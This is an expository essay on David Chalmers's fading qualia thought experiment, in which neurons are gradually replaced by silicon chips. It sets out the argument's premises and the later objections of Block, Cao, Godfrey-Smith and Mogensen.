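# Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument and the Principle of Organizational Invariance

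## What the principle of organizational invariance says

The fading qualia argument is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind about whether the material of a brain matters to the experience that goes with it. David Chalmers gave the argument its best-known form in 1995. He imagined replacing a person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips that do the same work. He concluded that the person's experience would most probably stay the same throughout, and he took this as support for the principle of organizational invariance. This is roughly the claim that two systems whose parts affect one another in the same way have the same experiences, whether the parts are cells, chips or something else.

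Qualia are the properties of what an experience is like for the one who has it, such as the look of bright red or the throb of a headache. Most people in this debate accept that qualia depend on the physical world in some lawful way. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, separates two questions about that dependence. The first is how strong it is. Experience may be nothing over and above a physical process, or a contingent law, like the law of gravity, may connect the two. The second is which physical properties of a brain experience depends on. Some writers have proposed its biochemistry, others its quantum mechanics, and Chalmers proposes its functional organization. The paper addresses only the second question, though the principle of organizational invariance is easy to misread as an answer to the first.

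### Functional organization

A functional organization is an abstract pattern of cause and effect. Chalmers specifies one by giving the number of components, the number of possible states for each component, and a set of dependency rules. The rules determine how each component's state depends on inputs and on the earlier states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on those earlier states. The specification leaves out what the components are.

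A system of three parts is enough to see how this works. Call the parts A, B and C, and let each be either on or off. Time moves in ticks. At each tick A takes the value that the outside input had one tick earlier, and B takes the value that A had. C goes on if A and B were both on, and otherwise goes off. A lamp shines whenever C is on. Starting with all three parts off and an input of "on" twice running, the system goes through these states:

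| Tick | Input | A | B | C (lamp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off | off | off |
| 1 | on | on | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | off |
| 3 | off | off | on | on |
| 4 | off | off | off | off |

The lamp shines only after two "on" inputs in a row, so the system has a simple memory. An engineer could build it from three relays, with a closed contact for "on". Three people at desks could also do it, each with a card that is white on one side and black on the other. Each time a bell rings, they pass notes reporting which side was up. Anna turns her card black if the note from outside the room reads "on". Ben copies what Anna's card showed, and Carla turns hers black if the other two were both black. The relays and the people have almost nothing physical in common, but one can pair each relay with a person and each position of a contact with a side of a card so that every dependency matches.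 In Chalmers's term, both systems *realize* the same functional organization.

The dependencies must be real. If the three people ignored the notes and turned their cards by a script that happened to list the rows of the table, their cards would go through the right sequence, but a different input would not change what they did. They would therefore not realize the organization. Chalmers (1995), in *The Conscious Mind*, which contains the longer version of the argument, uses this point to answer the worry that a brain's organization might arise by accident in the Bolivian economy or a pail of water. If a system has a billion parts with ten states each, the whole system has a number of possible states equal to one followed by a billion zeros, and each must reliably lead to the right next state. Chalmers thinks it extraordinarily unlikely that anything would meet this condition without natural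 selection, though someone could also deliberately copy a system that natural selection had shaped.

### Grain, timing and isomorphs

A physical system has many functional organizations, depending on how finely one divides it, and a coarse division can leave out details that determine the system's behaviour. If one treats A and B as a single part whose states are "both on" and "not both on", no rule gives the next state from the current state and the input. From "not both on", an input of "on" sometimes leads to "both on" and sometimes does not, depending on whether A was on, which the coarser description omits. Chalmers's example is the two hemispheres of the brain, which probably realize some simple two-part organization. A very simple device could have that organization without any of a person's behaviour.

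He therefore restricts the principle to organization at a "fine enough grain", meaning fine enough to determine the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. The level of single neurons probably suffices. He allows that a coarser level might also suffice, and in the book he leaves room for a finer one. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, turn out to contribute, they count as parts too.

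Even with this restriction, the principle requires more than identical behavior. A device that kept a written record of recent inputs and looked them up could light its lamp on exactly the same occasions as the relays, with nothing inside it that corresponds to A or B. The principle does not apply to that device, or to a robot that behaves like a person but is organized quite differently inside.

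Two systems with the same organization must also be in corresponding states when they are compared. Chalmers's sleeping twin may share his organization in a loose sense, but does not share his experiences while asleep. Likewise, the relays at tick 2 correspond to the people at tick 2, not at tick 0. Chalmers calls two systems functional isomorphs when they share an organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states.

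### The principle and its limits

According to the principle of organizational invariance, if a system has conscious experiences, then every functional isomorph of that system has qualitatively identical experiences. Each system has its own experiences, but they are exactly alike in character, as two prints of one photograph are alike. The chemistry of a brain therefore matters to experience only insofar as it helps determine the brain's functional organization.

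The principle is conditional. Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that it could be true even if the only possible isomorphs of a conscious brain were made of neurons, glia and the like, and Chalmers accepts this. If no silicon part could do what a neuron does, a silicon isomorph of a brain could not exist, and the principle would remain true without ever applying to silicon. Concluding from the principle that a particular machine would be conscious therefore requires a separate reason to think the machine is an isomorph of something conscious.

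The principle also concerns natural possibility, which is what the laws of nature in our world allow. Logical possibility is much broader because it includes anything that involves no contradiction. For example, it is logically possible for a plate released in a vacuum above a planet's surface to fly upward, but the laws of nature forbid it. Similarly, Chalmers claims that an isomorph of a conscious person could not lack experience under our laws of nature, even if the description of one without experience contains no contradiction.

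This is how he can hold the principle and also defend the logical possibility of zombies, beings physically identical to a conscious person but without any experience. Earlier in *The Conscious Mind* he uses such cases to argue that the physical facts do not logically guarantee the facts about experience. If he is right, there could have been a world physically identical to ours in which nobody felt anything. That world would lack the laws that connect experience with physical systems in ours, and the principle of organizational invariance is a proposal about what those laws look like. Being able to conceive of a world without a law does not refute the law, just as, in Chalmers's comparison, one cannot refute Einstein by observing that a world without relativity is intelligible. Many people who can conceive of a zombie have no doubt that an actual physical duplicate of a conscious person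 would be conscious.

Chalmers calls the resulting position nonreductive functionalism. Functionalism is usually a thesis about what mental states are. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) takes it to be the view that pain, for example, is a functional state, meaning a state defined by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states. The principle follows directly from this view, because systems with the same functional states would have the same experiences. Chalmers makes the weaker claim that the organization is accompanied by the experience as a matter of natural law, which allows the two to be different things. His claim is compatible with some forms of physicalism and with property dualism, the view he favours, on which experience is a further, non-physical property of physical systems.

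Chalmers gives two reasons for thinking that the thought experiments cannot establish the stronger view. First, he finds the scenarios they lead to, in which experience fades or switches while the person notices nothing, very implausible but still intelligible. Second, even if those scenarios were contradictory, it would follow at most that if one system with organization F has a certain experience, then so does every other system with F. Concluding that F is sufficient for the experience also requires the premise that some system with F has it, which people know as an empirical fact from their own case. A philosopher could make that premise a necessary truth by assuming that words for experience have functional meanings, but this would assume the view in dispute.

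### Absent and inverted qualia

In 1995 many philosophers rejected the principle. Some thought consciousness requires the right biochemistry, so an isomorph made of the wrong material would have no experience at all. This is the hypothesis of absent qualia, and its defenders mostly argued for it by describing isomorphs so outlandish that it seems absurd to think they are conscious.

Block supplied the most famous examples. He imagines a body that looks human from outside but has a hollow head. Inside, nerves from the sense organs connect to a bank of lights, buttons drive the nerves that move the body, and a crowd of little men watches the lights and presses the buttons. A card on a bulletin board shows the system's current state. Each man has one trivial job. For example, if the card reads G and light 17 comes on, one man presses a certain button and changes the card to M. If the men together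 carry out every line of a table that describes some person, the body behaves as that person would. In a larger version, the population of China does the work, and radio links replace the connections between neurons. Block objects that functionalism is too liberal because it ascribes minds to things that have none. John Searle raised a similar objection in the 1980 paper that introduced the Chinese room, using water pipes and wind machines that someone could arrange to run any program.

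Paul and Patricia Churchland objected in 1981 that China has far too few people to simulate a brain. The human retina alone can receive about 10 to the power of 30 million different patterns of input, so a scheme that needs one person for each pattern could not be carried out. Chalmers answers that the patterns are combinations of the states of about a hundred million cells, so a hundred million people, one for each cell, can represent all of them. The same holds for the brain's internal states. His answer also shows that the version of the story relevant to his principle is the one in which each person plays one neuron, because an isomorph in his sense needs parts that relate to one another as neurons do. In Block's version, each little man stands for a line in a table.

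Chalmers grants that it is counterintuitive that such a nation could be conscious, but replies that it is just as counterintuitive that a brain could be. Nobody who looked at a lump of grey matter without already knowing would guess that it gave rise to experience, "and yet it happens". If the nation were sped up by a factor of a million or so and shrunk to the size of a head, it would look much like a brain with tiny people in place of neurons, and it is hard to say why neurons should be any better at producing experience.

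This reply takes away the intuition's force, but it does not show that the nation would be conscious. The two cases are also not quite parallel because, as Block notes, we know that neurons can support experience but not whether people with radios can. Chalmers concedes this and says the issue remains open. He is not sure that the burden of proof is his, but he agrees to take it on.

Some defenders of absent qualia have appealed to blindsight, a real condition usually caused by damage to the visual cortex. People with blindsight can tell apart things in a region of the visual field where they seem to have no visual experience. Their visual processing is organized differently from other people's, so they are not a counterexample to the principle. Chalmers points out that their access to the visual information is indirect and that they cannot use it to guide behaviour in the ordinary way. People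 suspected an absence of experience only because of this difference in functioning.

Other philosophers, including Sydney Shoemaker and Terence Horgan, accepted that an isomorph might be conscious but suggested that its experiences might differ from the original's. Such an isomorph would sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones as well as anyone and call the ripe ones red, but it would see them in the color that other people see when they look at the sky. This is the hypothesis of inverted qualia. If such an inversion is naturally possible, then a system's organization determines whether it has experience but not what that experience is like.

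Chalmers mentions that something close to colour inversion may actually occur. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin drew attention to two genetic abnormalities of the retina. In one, the cones that normally respond to reddish light respond like the green-sensitive ones, and in the other the reverse happens. Either abnormality alone causes red-green colour blindness, but someone with both would behave almost normally and might see the two colours swapped. Near-normal behaviour does not make that person a functional isomorph of anyone else, so the case makes inversion somewhat more plausible without counting against the principle.

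By this point each side had its intuitions, but experiments were hard to devise and neither side could show that the other was wrong. Chalmers hoped to break the deadlock by asking about the systems that lie between a brain and its silicon isomorph. He devised the fading qualia argument against absent qualia and a companion argument, in which a switch toggles between a neural and a silicon circuit, chiefly against inverted qualia. He does not claim that either is a proof, but they are meant to show that the alternatives to the principle are harder to accept than their defenders had noticed.

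### Earlier replacement stories

The idea of gradually replacing a brain predates Chalmers's 1995 paper. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, used it in *The ‘causal power’ of machines* (1980), a short commentary on Searle's Chinese room paper. Searle had argued that a mind needs the causal powers of a brain and that running a program does not confer them. Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing someone's brain cells one by one, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. He suggested that, on Searle's view, this person would keep talking just as before but at some stage stop meaning anything by it. The scenario concerns meaning rather than experience, and Chalmers notes that Pylyshyn gives no systematic argument with it. In 1982, Steven Savitt published a note in the same journal on the "brain simulator reply" to the Chinese room, which holds that a program that copied a Chinese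 speaker's brain neuron by neuron would understand Chinese.

The argument closest to Chalmers's is in Tom Cuda's *Against Neural Chauvinism* (1985). The paper addresses only physicalists who, like Searle, reject functionalism because it implies that a brain simulator made of water pipes would be conscious. In Cuda's thought experiment, a subject named Fred agrees to a series of operations in which homunculi (tiny people with an excellent knowledge of neurophysiology) replace his neurons, beginning with a single one. Each homunculus carries a device that can read and change the state of a neuron.

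Chalmers regards Cuda's argument as much like his own, with a slightly different moral. They disagree about a person partway through the series who is badly mistaken about his own experience. Cuda held that describing such a person makes no sense, because if it did, it would also make sense to suppose that we are mistaken in the same way. Chalmers thinks this supposition does make sense, but says that each of us can rule it out in our own case because we have the bright red experience and are directly aware of it. On his view, the mistaken person is a coherent possibility, so he needs another reason to believe that the laws of nature rule out such a person.

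## Joe at the basketball game: the argument and its premises

### From one neuron to a whole brain

The fading qualia argument is a reductio ad absurdum. Chalmers assumes the claim he wants to refute, that absent qualia are naturally possible, and derives something unacceptable from it. If the claim is true, a conscious person could have a functional isomorph that has no experience at all, because of some difference unrelated to its organization. Chalmers supposes that the isomorph's brain consists of silicon chips instead of neurons, and he calls it Robot. The conscious person is Chalmers himself, though Mogensen calls the person Dave when retelling the story.

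In the thought experiment, a surgeon turns Dave into a copy of Robot in very small steps. She first replaces one neuron with a chip connected to the same neighbours. Tiny transducers on the chip pick up the electrical signals and chemical ions that the neuron would have picked up and convert them into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal, and effectors convert the result into the electrical and chemical outputs that the neuron would have produced. In the book, Chalmers adds that the method of computing does not matter. The chip might use a look-up table that pairs each input with the right output, or it might simulate the processes inside the cell. As long as its outputs are right, the neighbouring neurons and the rest of the brain go on as before.

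Next she replaces a neuron beside the first. If both chips kept all their transducers and effectors, one would convert a digital result into chemicals and the other would convert it back. She therefore replaces the interface between them with the kind of connection that joins the corresponding two chips in Robot. As she replaces more neurons, the group of neighbouring chips grows. Biochemistry remains only in the neurons outside the group and at its border, where chips still have to exchange ions with cells. Once she has replaced the last neuron, the result is essentially a copy of Robot.

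Removing the interfaces matters to the argument because, if they stayed, the last system would consist of a hundred billion chips that still exchanged brain chemicals. Someone who thought that experience depends on those chemicals could then accept that this system is conscious while denying that Robot is.

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), an essay about moving a mind from a brain to a computer, describes a version in which tiny robots, rather than a surgeon, replace the neurons. Each robot attaches itself to a neuron, learns to simulate it and then takes its place, perhaps sending the processing by radio to a computer outside the skull. The process might take hours or years. In every version, the brain stays connected to a body throughout, receiving input from the senses and controlling the limbs. Every system along the way has Dave's functional organization.

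### What Joe experiences and what he says

Dave is at a basketball game, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. Fans are shouting around him, he can smell junk food, and his head is throbbing. Robot, in the same situation, processes the same inputs and behaves the same way, but by hypothesis experiences nothing. The early systems in the series presumably have experiences much like Dave's, and the late ones have little or no experience. Chalmers asks what it is like to be the systems in the middle.

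Experience might disappear suddenly, so that one system has it in full and the next has none. If it doesn't, it fades gradually. To examine fading, Chalmers considers a system about halfway along the series, which he calls Joe. Joe's experience has degraded considerably but has not yet disappeared.

What Joe's experience would be like is unclear. His reds and yellows might have become tepid pink and murky brown, or extremely faint, or almost black, and there are probably ways of fading that nobody can conceive. For concreteness, Chalmers supposes that Joe sees faded pink where Dave sees bright red, hears the shouting as a distant rumble, and feels the headache as only a mild twinge. Many shades of red that look different to Dave look the same to Joe. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers describes fading as a loss of complexity. A half-replaced person might have lost visual experience but kept auditory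 experience, for example, or might see in black and white where the original saw colours that vary along three dimensions.

Nothing that Joe says or does gives this away. He exclaims about the vivid uniforms, and he may complain about the noise. If a friend asks about the reds, he describes subtle differences between them. His visual system still responds differently to slightly different wavelengths, so he would also pass any test of colour discrimination that Dave would pass. Worse, in Chalmers's view, Joe also judges that he has rich experiences, and he cannot find out that he is wrong.

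### The argument in steps

Chalmers presents the argument in prose. With the steps numbered and the five premises named, it runs as follows:

1. A silicon isomorph of Dave without experience is naturally possible. (Assumption for the reductio.)
2. If such an isomorph is naturally possible, so is a series of isomorphs leading from Dave to it by very small steps. (Replacement premise.)
3. Along that series, experience either vanishes in one step or first becomes dimmer and poorer in quality. (Two-outcomes premise.)
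4. Rich experience does not vanish in one tiny step. (Continuity premise.)
5. So the series would include a system, Joe, that is conscious but has much dimmer and poorer experience than Dave. (From 1 to 4.)
6. A system's functional organization fixes what it believes and judges about its experience. (Belief premise.)
7. So Joe believes that he has bright and varied experience like Dave's, and he is systematically wrong. (From 5 and 6.)
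8. A conscious, rational being whose thinking is unimpaired is not systematically wrong about its own experience. (Introspection premise.)
9. Joe is conscious and rational, and his thinking is unimpaired because it works exactly as Dave's does. So he is not systematically wrong, which contradicts 7. The assumption is therefore false.

Step 9 treats impairment as a matter of functional organization, so Joe cannot be impaired if Dave is not. Mogensen notes that Block has since called this question-begging, but Mogensen expects someone could repair the argument, since something bizarre is clearly going on in Joe's case. If step 9 holds, an opponent has to reject one of the five premises.

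### The case for the premises

The replacement premise is supported by the fact that the specification of a functional organization doesn't include what the parts are made of. Replacing a part with another that has the same dependencies therefore preserves the organization, and the specification doesn't rule out replacing the parts one at a time. Whether the surgery is physically possible is a separate question, and the science-fiction objection below depends on the answer.

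The two-outcomes premise starts from the contrast between Dave, who has rich experience, and Robot, who has none, so something must change between them. Suppose vividness could be rated from 0 to 100, with Dave at 100 and Robot at 0. If no single replacement lowers the rating by more than 1 point, the first system to reach 50 or less must still be above 49, because the system before it was above 50. Some system would therefore have about half of Dave's vividness. Nobody has such a scale, and vividness is only one of the things that could fade, but Chalmers reasons in the same way about distinctions between shades. If they all remained until they vanished together, that would be another sudden disappearance.

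The premise leaves out some possibilities. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, suggests that the amount of experience could decrease without any change in its quality. Mogensen suggests that there may be no definite fact about whether the systems in the middle have experience at all.

Chalmers spends little time on the continuity premise because he finds its denial close to bizarre. If it were false, replacing a single neuron could abolish a whole field of experience. The surgeon could switch back and forth between the neuron and its chip, and the field would blink in and out of existence. Any point at which this happened, such as 50 or 25 percent neural, would be arbitrary. The laws of nature would also contain a "brute discontinuity" of a sort found nowhere else.

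In a footnote, Chalmers considers whether experience might behave like systems in nonlinear dynamics, where a small change in one magnitude can produce a large change in another. The dependence in these systems is still continuous, so a smaller change in the first magnitude would have produced an intermediate value of the second. If experience behaved this way, it would also have intermediate states, and so it would still fade. Chalmers adds that this sensitivity generally comes from the combined effect of many gradual, more basic dependencies. In all fundamental laws known so far, he claims, one magnitude depends continuously on another, and no combination of continuous dependencies can produce a discontinuous one.

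Because the surgeon replaces whole neurons, a steep enough slope could take experience from rich to absent during one replacement without any break in the underlying law. Chalmers answers by repeating the experiment inside the neuron. In the version in *Mind Uploading*, he replaces the crucial component by exchanging ten or more subcomponents in turn. Either experience fades across the subcomponents or one of them is crucial, in which case he divides that one too. The process ends with either fading or a tiny component, perhaps a few molecules, whose replacement extinguishes all experience. If there is fading, Joe may be someone with a single half-converted neuron, and the rest of the argument applies to him as long as that neuron still does its work.

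The case for continuity generalizes from other laws. On Chalmers's view, the laws that connect experience with physical systems are additional fundamental laws, and they might not resemble the ones already known. He accepts that sudden disappearance "cannot be disproved" and claims only that it is very implausible. The philosophers Sebastián and Martínez, whom Mogensen discusses, have since looked for an exception in bifurcations, where a smooth change in one quantity makes a system's stable state disappear or become unstable.

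The belief premise assumes that any difference in belief corresponds to a difference in the system's internal processes, even if behaviour stays the same. Chalmers says that only a dualist of a very strong variety could deny this. At the level of neurons and chips, every process in Joe has a counterpart in Dave. Joe's remaining neurons do the same thing as their counterparts in Dave, where they help support the belief that the uniforms are bright. Nothing in Joe could support a further belief that everything has gone dim. This also rules out Searle's imagined patient, who notices the loss but cannot make his mouth report it.

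In an endnote to the book, Chalmers allows that Joe's belief that he is having a red experience might be true. Experience may partly constitute a person's beliefs about experience, so Joe's concept of a red experience might refer to the pinkish experiences he actually has when he looks at red things. But Joe could still be wrong about whether two experiences differ. Suppose a player's shirt and shorts are two slightly different reds, and Joe judges that they look different to him. If they look exactly the same to him, his judgment is false whatever he means by "red."

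The remaining premise, about introspection, is the one the argument depends on most. Chalmers presents it as an empirical regularity. In every familiar case, he says, conscious beings can generally form accurate judgments about their experience when they are not distracted or irrational. They also need the relevant concepts, so the premise does not imply that a mouse has accurate opinions about its sensations. Nor does it apply to Robot. If Robot has no experience at all, Chalmers thinks it may be reasonable to suppose that it could be so misguided, since in a sense there is nobody there to be wrong. Joe is a problem because he is conscious and still gets nearly everything about his experience wrong.

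Chalmers compares Joe with ordinary cases in which experience is fainter or less rich. When people fall asleep, their experience gradually fades, but so does their functioning. Drowsy people do not believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences, unless they have started to dream, in which case they may well be having them. A dog's experience of colour is less rich than a person's, and the dog is correspondingly worse at telling colours apart. Chalmers expects the same pattern along the evolutionary line from people back to trilobites. Joe's experience, by contrast, fades while his functioning stays constant. He can still tell the shades apart, and he wrongly judges that his experience reflects the differences between them.

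These comparisons give the premise only limited support, because dogs and sleepers all have nervous systems made of living cells. Someone who thinks silicon cannot support experience will expect experience and functioning to diverge only in brains that contain silicon, and nobody has observed such a brain. Chalmers can reply that this would be a strong dissociation between consciousness and cognition, and that nothing observed so far gives a reason to expect one. He also has to account for people who are badly wrong about their own experience, such as some patients who deny that they are blind. He regards their thinking as impaired, so he limits the premise to beings with unimpaired thinking.

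### What follows about Robot

If the premises are true, the laws of nature do not allow a silicon isomorph of Dave that lacks experience, so Robot is conscious. The numbered argument rules out only a Robot with no experience, not one with dim experience. Like Joe, a Robot with dim experience would be conscious and rational, but the beliefs it shared with Dave about bright colours and loud noises would be false. The belief and introspection premises rule out such a Robot without needing a series of operations. Chalmers concludes that qualia do not fade at all when chips replace neurons, and that a system like Joe has experiences as rich as the original's.

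The argument does not show that Robot's experiences are the same in kind as Dave's. Robot might have a blue experience where Dave has a red one. Chalmers explains why considering the systems in between does not exclude this possibility. A system midway between Dave and an inverted Robot might have an experience midway between red and blue, as intense as Dave's and with every distinction between shades preserved. When such a system claims that two shades look different to it, or that a colour is glaring, it is right. Its experience of ripe tomatoes differs from Dave's, but anyone who believes in inverted qualia already accepts that such differences go unnoticed. The introspection premise therefore does not rule out such a system. The fading argument establishes only part of the principle of organizational invariance, and Chalmers relies on the companion argument for the rest.

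Chalmers calls the reasoning a "plausibility argument". He says that proof is generally not available in this area, where one cannot even disprove the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being. An opponent who still believes in absent qualia has to accept either that rich experience can vanish in one tiny step or that a fully rational being can be massively mistaken about its experience.

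The conclusion follows from the premises, so one's doubt about it should not exceed one's combined doubt about them. Suppose someone accepts that Joe's thinking is unimpaired and gives each of the five premises a 5 percent chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is then no more than 25 percent, so this person should be at least 75 percent confident that a silicon isomorph without experience is impossible. Chalmers is more confident than that. In the paper he judges it very unlikely that absent qualia are possible, and in the book he says they are "almost certainly impossible". At the time he thought the companion argument was stronger still, but Mogensen points out that by 2010 he had come to prefer the fading argument.

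Chalmers compares his thought experiments with Schrödinger's cat. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger imagined a cat in a closed box with a device that kills it if a certain atom decays. Quantum mechanics, applied straightforwardly to the whole box, describes the cat as a combination of alive and dead until someone looks. The thought experiment does not settle which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, but every interpretation has to account for the cat, and some accounts are more plausible than others. Chalmers thinks every theory of consciousness similarly has to account for Joe.

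In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers also predicts how people would react if partial replacement became common. If the fading hypothesis were true, many people would have highly degraded experience while insisting that nothing had changed. He thinks hardly anyone whose friends or relatives had partly silicon brains would take this seriously. He may be right, but such confidence would be little evidence against fading, because the friends and relatives would behave the same way whether or not their experience had faded.

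### Homunculi and a single clerk

The argument doesn't depend on the replacements being silicon. Chalmers extends it to Block's population by having tiny homunculi replace the neurons one at a time, until a network of them controls the body. If tiny people seem objectionable, people of normal size can do the same work from outside the body, using radio connections. In the book, Chalmers instead starts from the silicon isomorph. He expands it until it covers many square miles and slows it down so that signals reach the chips at a rate people could handle. People then replace the chips one by one, each taking care to send the right outputs. Every stage has Dave's organization, so experience must again stay, fade or suddenly disappear, and the last two are as implausible as before.

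The series can continue until only one person is left. The homunculi gradually take on more components each and keep a written record of each component's state. The three-part system from the previous section shows how this works. At tick 2, the input is off, A and B are on, and C is off. A single clerk with these states written in a row on a sheet of paper writes the next row underneath. A goes off because the input is off, B stays on because A was on, and C goes on because A and B were both on. He has to work from the old row, because if he changed A to "off" first and then copied A to B, B would wrongly go off.

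The clerk's sheet has the same pattern of dependencies as the three relays, because he would have written a different new row if an entry in the old row had been different. A clerk who did this for Dave's brain at an appropriate speed would preserve its organization in marks on paper. With Chalmers's round figure of 100 billion neurons, a clerk writing one entry per second would need about 3,200 years to finish a single new row, so either the clerk would have to be extraordinarily fast or the whole system extraordinarily slow.

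The result resembles Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Chalmers concludes that the clerk's system would have experiences, as long as it has the same causal organization as the brain. He does not expect the clerk to have those experiences, because the clerk only passes the effects of one mark on to another.

Many people will find this conclusion harder to believe than any of the premises. They can argue in reverse that since no arrangement of paper is conscious, one of the premises must be false. They can't tell from the argument which premise that is, but they still have to explain what happens to Joe.

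Chalmers suggests another extension, to systems whose organization is similar to Dave's but not identical. The principle alone does not rule out that only Dave's exact organization gives rise to experience, in which case nobody else would have any. But if we imagine changing Dave's organization gradually while he remains rational and mostly keeps his beliefs about his experience, much the same reasoning makes it likely that his experience would survive the changes.

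Chalmers does not think the argument extends to every system that behaves like Dave. One such system is Block's giant look-up table, which stores an output for every possible pattern of inputs and which most people do not think is conscious. Chalmers gives two reasons why the argument does not apply to it. First, Joe had to be wrong about his experience because his organization gave him Dave's judgments. A system on the way to the look-up table would work quite differently inside and need not share those judgments, just as a perfect actor playing Dave need not believe what Dave believes. Second, the argument relies on small steps, and it is unclear how anyone could get from Dave to the table by small steps that keep his behaviour the same. With large steps, a sudden loss of experience would be less implausible.

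### Is it a sorites argument?

A sorites argument, from the Greek word for heap, reaches an absurd conclusion through many small steps. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so repeating the step seems to show that a single grain is a heap. The neuron-by-neuron series looks suspiciously similar. The sorites version would be that Dave is conscious, that replacing one neuron in a conscious system leaves it conscious, and that an all-silicon system is therefore conscious.

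Chalmers replies that he never uses the middle claim. Sorites arguments usually ignore a continuum between two apparently opposite categories, such as heaps and non-heaps. He accepts that there might be a continuum between rich experience and none, and rejects the intermediate systems for a separate reason, which is that they would be wrong about their own experience.

The continuity premise cannot be applied repeatedly like a sorites step, although it also concerns the effect of a single small change. A sorites step leads from one heap to another, so it can be applied again. The continuity premise applies only to a system with rich experience, and it implies only that the next system has some experience. If that experience is not rich, the premise does not cover the next replacement. On the imaginary vividness scale, the premise rules out a fall from 100 to 0 but not one from 1 to 0.

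Chalmers allows that last small step only for the sake of argument. Mogensen quotes another passage in the book where Chalmers finds it odd to think that one extra element could make an unconscious system conscious. Chalmers also accepts that there are genuine sorites arguments in this area, and cites one that John Tienson published in 1987. His reply rebuts the charge that his argument has the same form as the heap argument, but it does not show that vagueness is irrelevant to the series.

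### Is it science fiction?

Others object that nobody could carry out the operations. Chalmers thinks a purely technological obstacle makes no difference, because the question is what such systems would experience if they existed. People already have artificial arms and legs, and he sees no reason in principle why an artificial neuron could not exist.

A better version of the objection concerns the border between chips and cells. Perhaps brains and silicon isomorphs are both possible but the mixed systems are not. The replacement premise would then be false, but the opening assumption would be unaffected. A chip might have too little room for its transducers and effectors, especially if it needs a store of chemicals to release. Chalmers answers that the store can be small, because the systems have to be isomorphic for only a few seconds. Alternatively, one could imagine the whole system on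 a larger scale.

If these suggestions failed, Chalmers would still expect gradual replacement to be possible between some pairs of systems. He asks whether the objector thinks the principle holds only for those systems. If so, the position seems arbitrary, and if not, the objector must have some deeper reason for rejecting the principle. The charge of arbitrariness is weaker if only living cells can replace living cells, because someone who thinks experience requires life could then accept everything the series of replacements shows.

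Silicon may also be unable to do a neuron's work, for instance because no computation could reproduce what a neuron does. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though Mogensen cites Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao in connection with the hypothesis that only cells such as neurons and glia could make up an isomorph of a conscious brain. If silicon could not do this work, the principle could still hold, but the reductio's starting assumption would be false for a reason unrelated to experience.

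## What a silicon neuron would copy and what it would leave out

Chalmers's surgeon starts by replacing one neuron with a chip that exchanges electrical signals and ions with the neighbouring cells. Neurons also do other things, and if silicon cannot do some of the ones that matter to the brain's organization, each chip would change that organization and the replacement premise would be false.

### What a neuron does besides firing

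A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along its output fibre. At most synapses, the junctions between neurons, the spike releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. A chip could plausibly reproduce this much of what a neuron does.

The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, draws on forty years of neuroscience to show how much more happens in the brain. Some signals bypass synapses, such as those that nitric oxide carries from blood vessels to nerve fibres by diffusing through the tissue. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including the startle response. The whole neuron may not be the right unit to replace. A single dendrite, one of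 the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, can produce local spikes and release neurotransmitter nearby, and this rarely affects the cell body.

Block made a similar list in a 2019 reply to the philosopher Michael Tye. He noted that neurotransmitters spread slowly into the fluid between cells, and that many types of molecules pass directly from one neuron to another through openings called gap junctions. He thought such processes might be difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space. He still granted Chalmers the scenario, because his main objection was a different one.

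A single molecule in a neuron can also have several functions. ATP supplies cells with energy and carries signals between them. A battery-powered chip would not need ATP as fuel, but it would still have to detect and release ATP wherever the original neuron did. A similar molecule might not work as a substitute. Neurons have receptors for both adenosine and guanosine, which are similar molecules, but Cao notes that their effects only partly overlap.

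Neurons also act together electrically. Ion movements too weak to trigger spikes contribute to brain waves, the rhythms that electrodes on the scalp can record. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, conjectures that felt experience depends on these large-scale rhythms combined with signals between individual cells. Part of his evidence comes from an experiment in which Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one, each flickering at a different rate. The flies usually attended to the large one. When the experimenters paired the small object with activity in a reward circuit, the flies attended to it more often, and a faster rhythm in their brains synchronized with its flicker.

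The experiment links the rhythm to attention, but the rhythm may contribute nothing beyond the spikes that accompany it. Block raises the further difficulty that flickering electric lights, which might be expected to disturb such rhythms, have no obvious effect on experience. Godfrey-Smith agrees that this is a good question but leaves it open.

A neuron's own activity also changes it, so it does not respond to the same stimulus twice in the same way. Chalmers allows the chip to work from a look-up table, but a table with one output for each present input would fail, because the right output also depends on past inputs. A table that included past inputs would need 2^100 rows, or about 10^30, even for a single on/off input and a memory of only 100 time steps. A chip that simulated the cell's internal state could use far less storage, and engineers can program chips to change with use. Chalmers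 can also point out that the systems have to match for only a few seconds. Cao allows that this capacity for change, called plasticity, may not matter much over a few hundred milliseconds, but she adds that some self-modification, such as adaptation to a stimulus, may matter even then.

### The case against a silicon isomorph

*Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2016) begins with the scale at which cells work. Metabolism takes place in water, among parts measured in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). At this scale, water molecules strike every larger molecule trillions of times per second, and the forces on the cell's working parts are much stronger than the forces those parts exert. A cell works by biasing this random motion so that, on average, it goes in a useful direction. Computers work on other principles, and engineers try to minimize their low-level physical changes.

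Godfrey-Smith claims that silicon parts would not do everything a neuron does. He does not claim that they would fall short even if they did. His view is therefore a kind of functionalism, on which the functions that matter include fine-grained ones, such as the signalling and self-maintenance within each cell. He thinks philosophers miss this point when they ask, as they usually do, whether experience requires the right material as well as the right organization.

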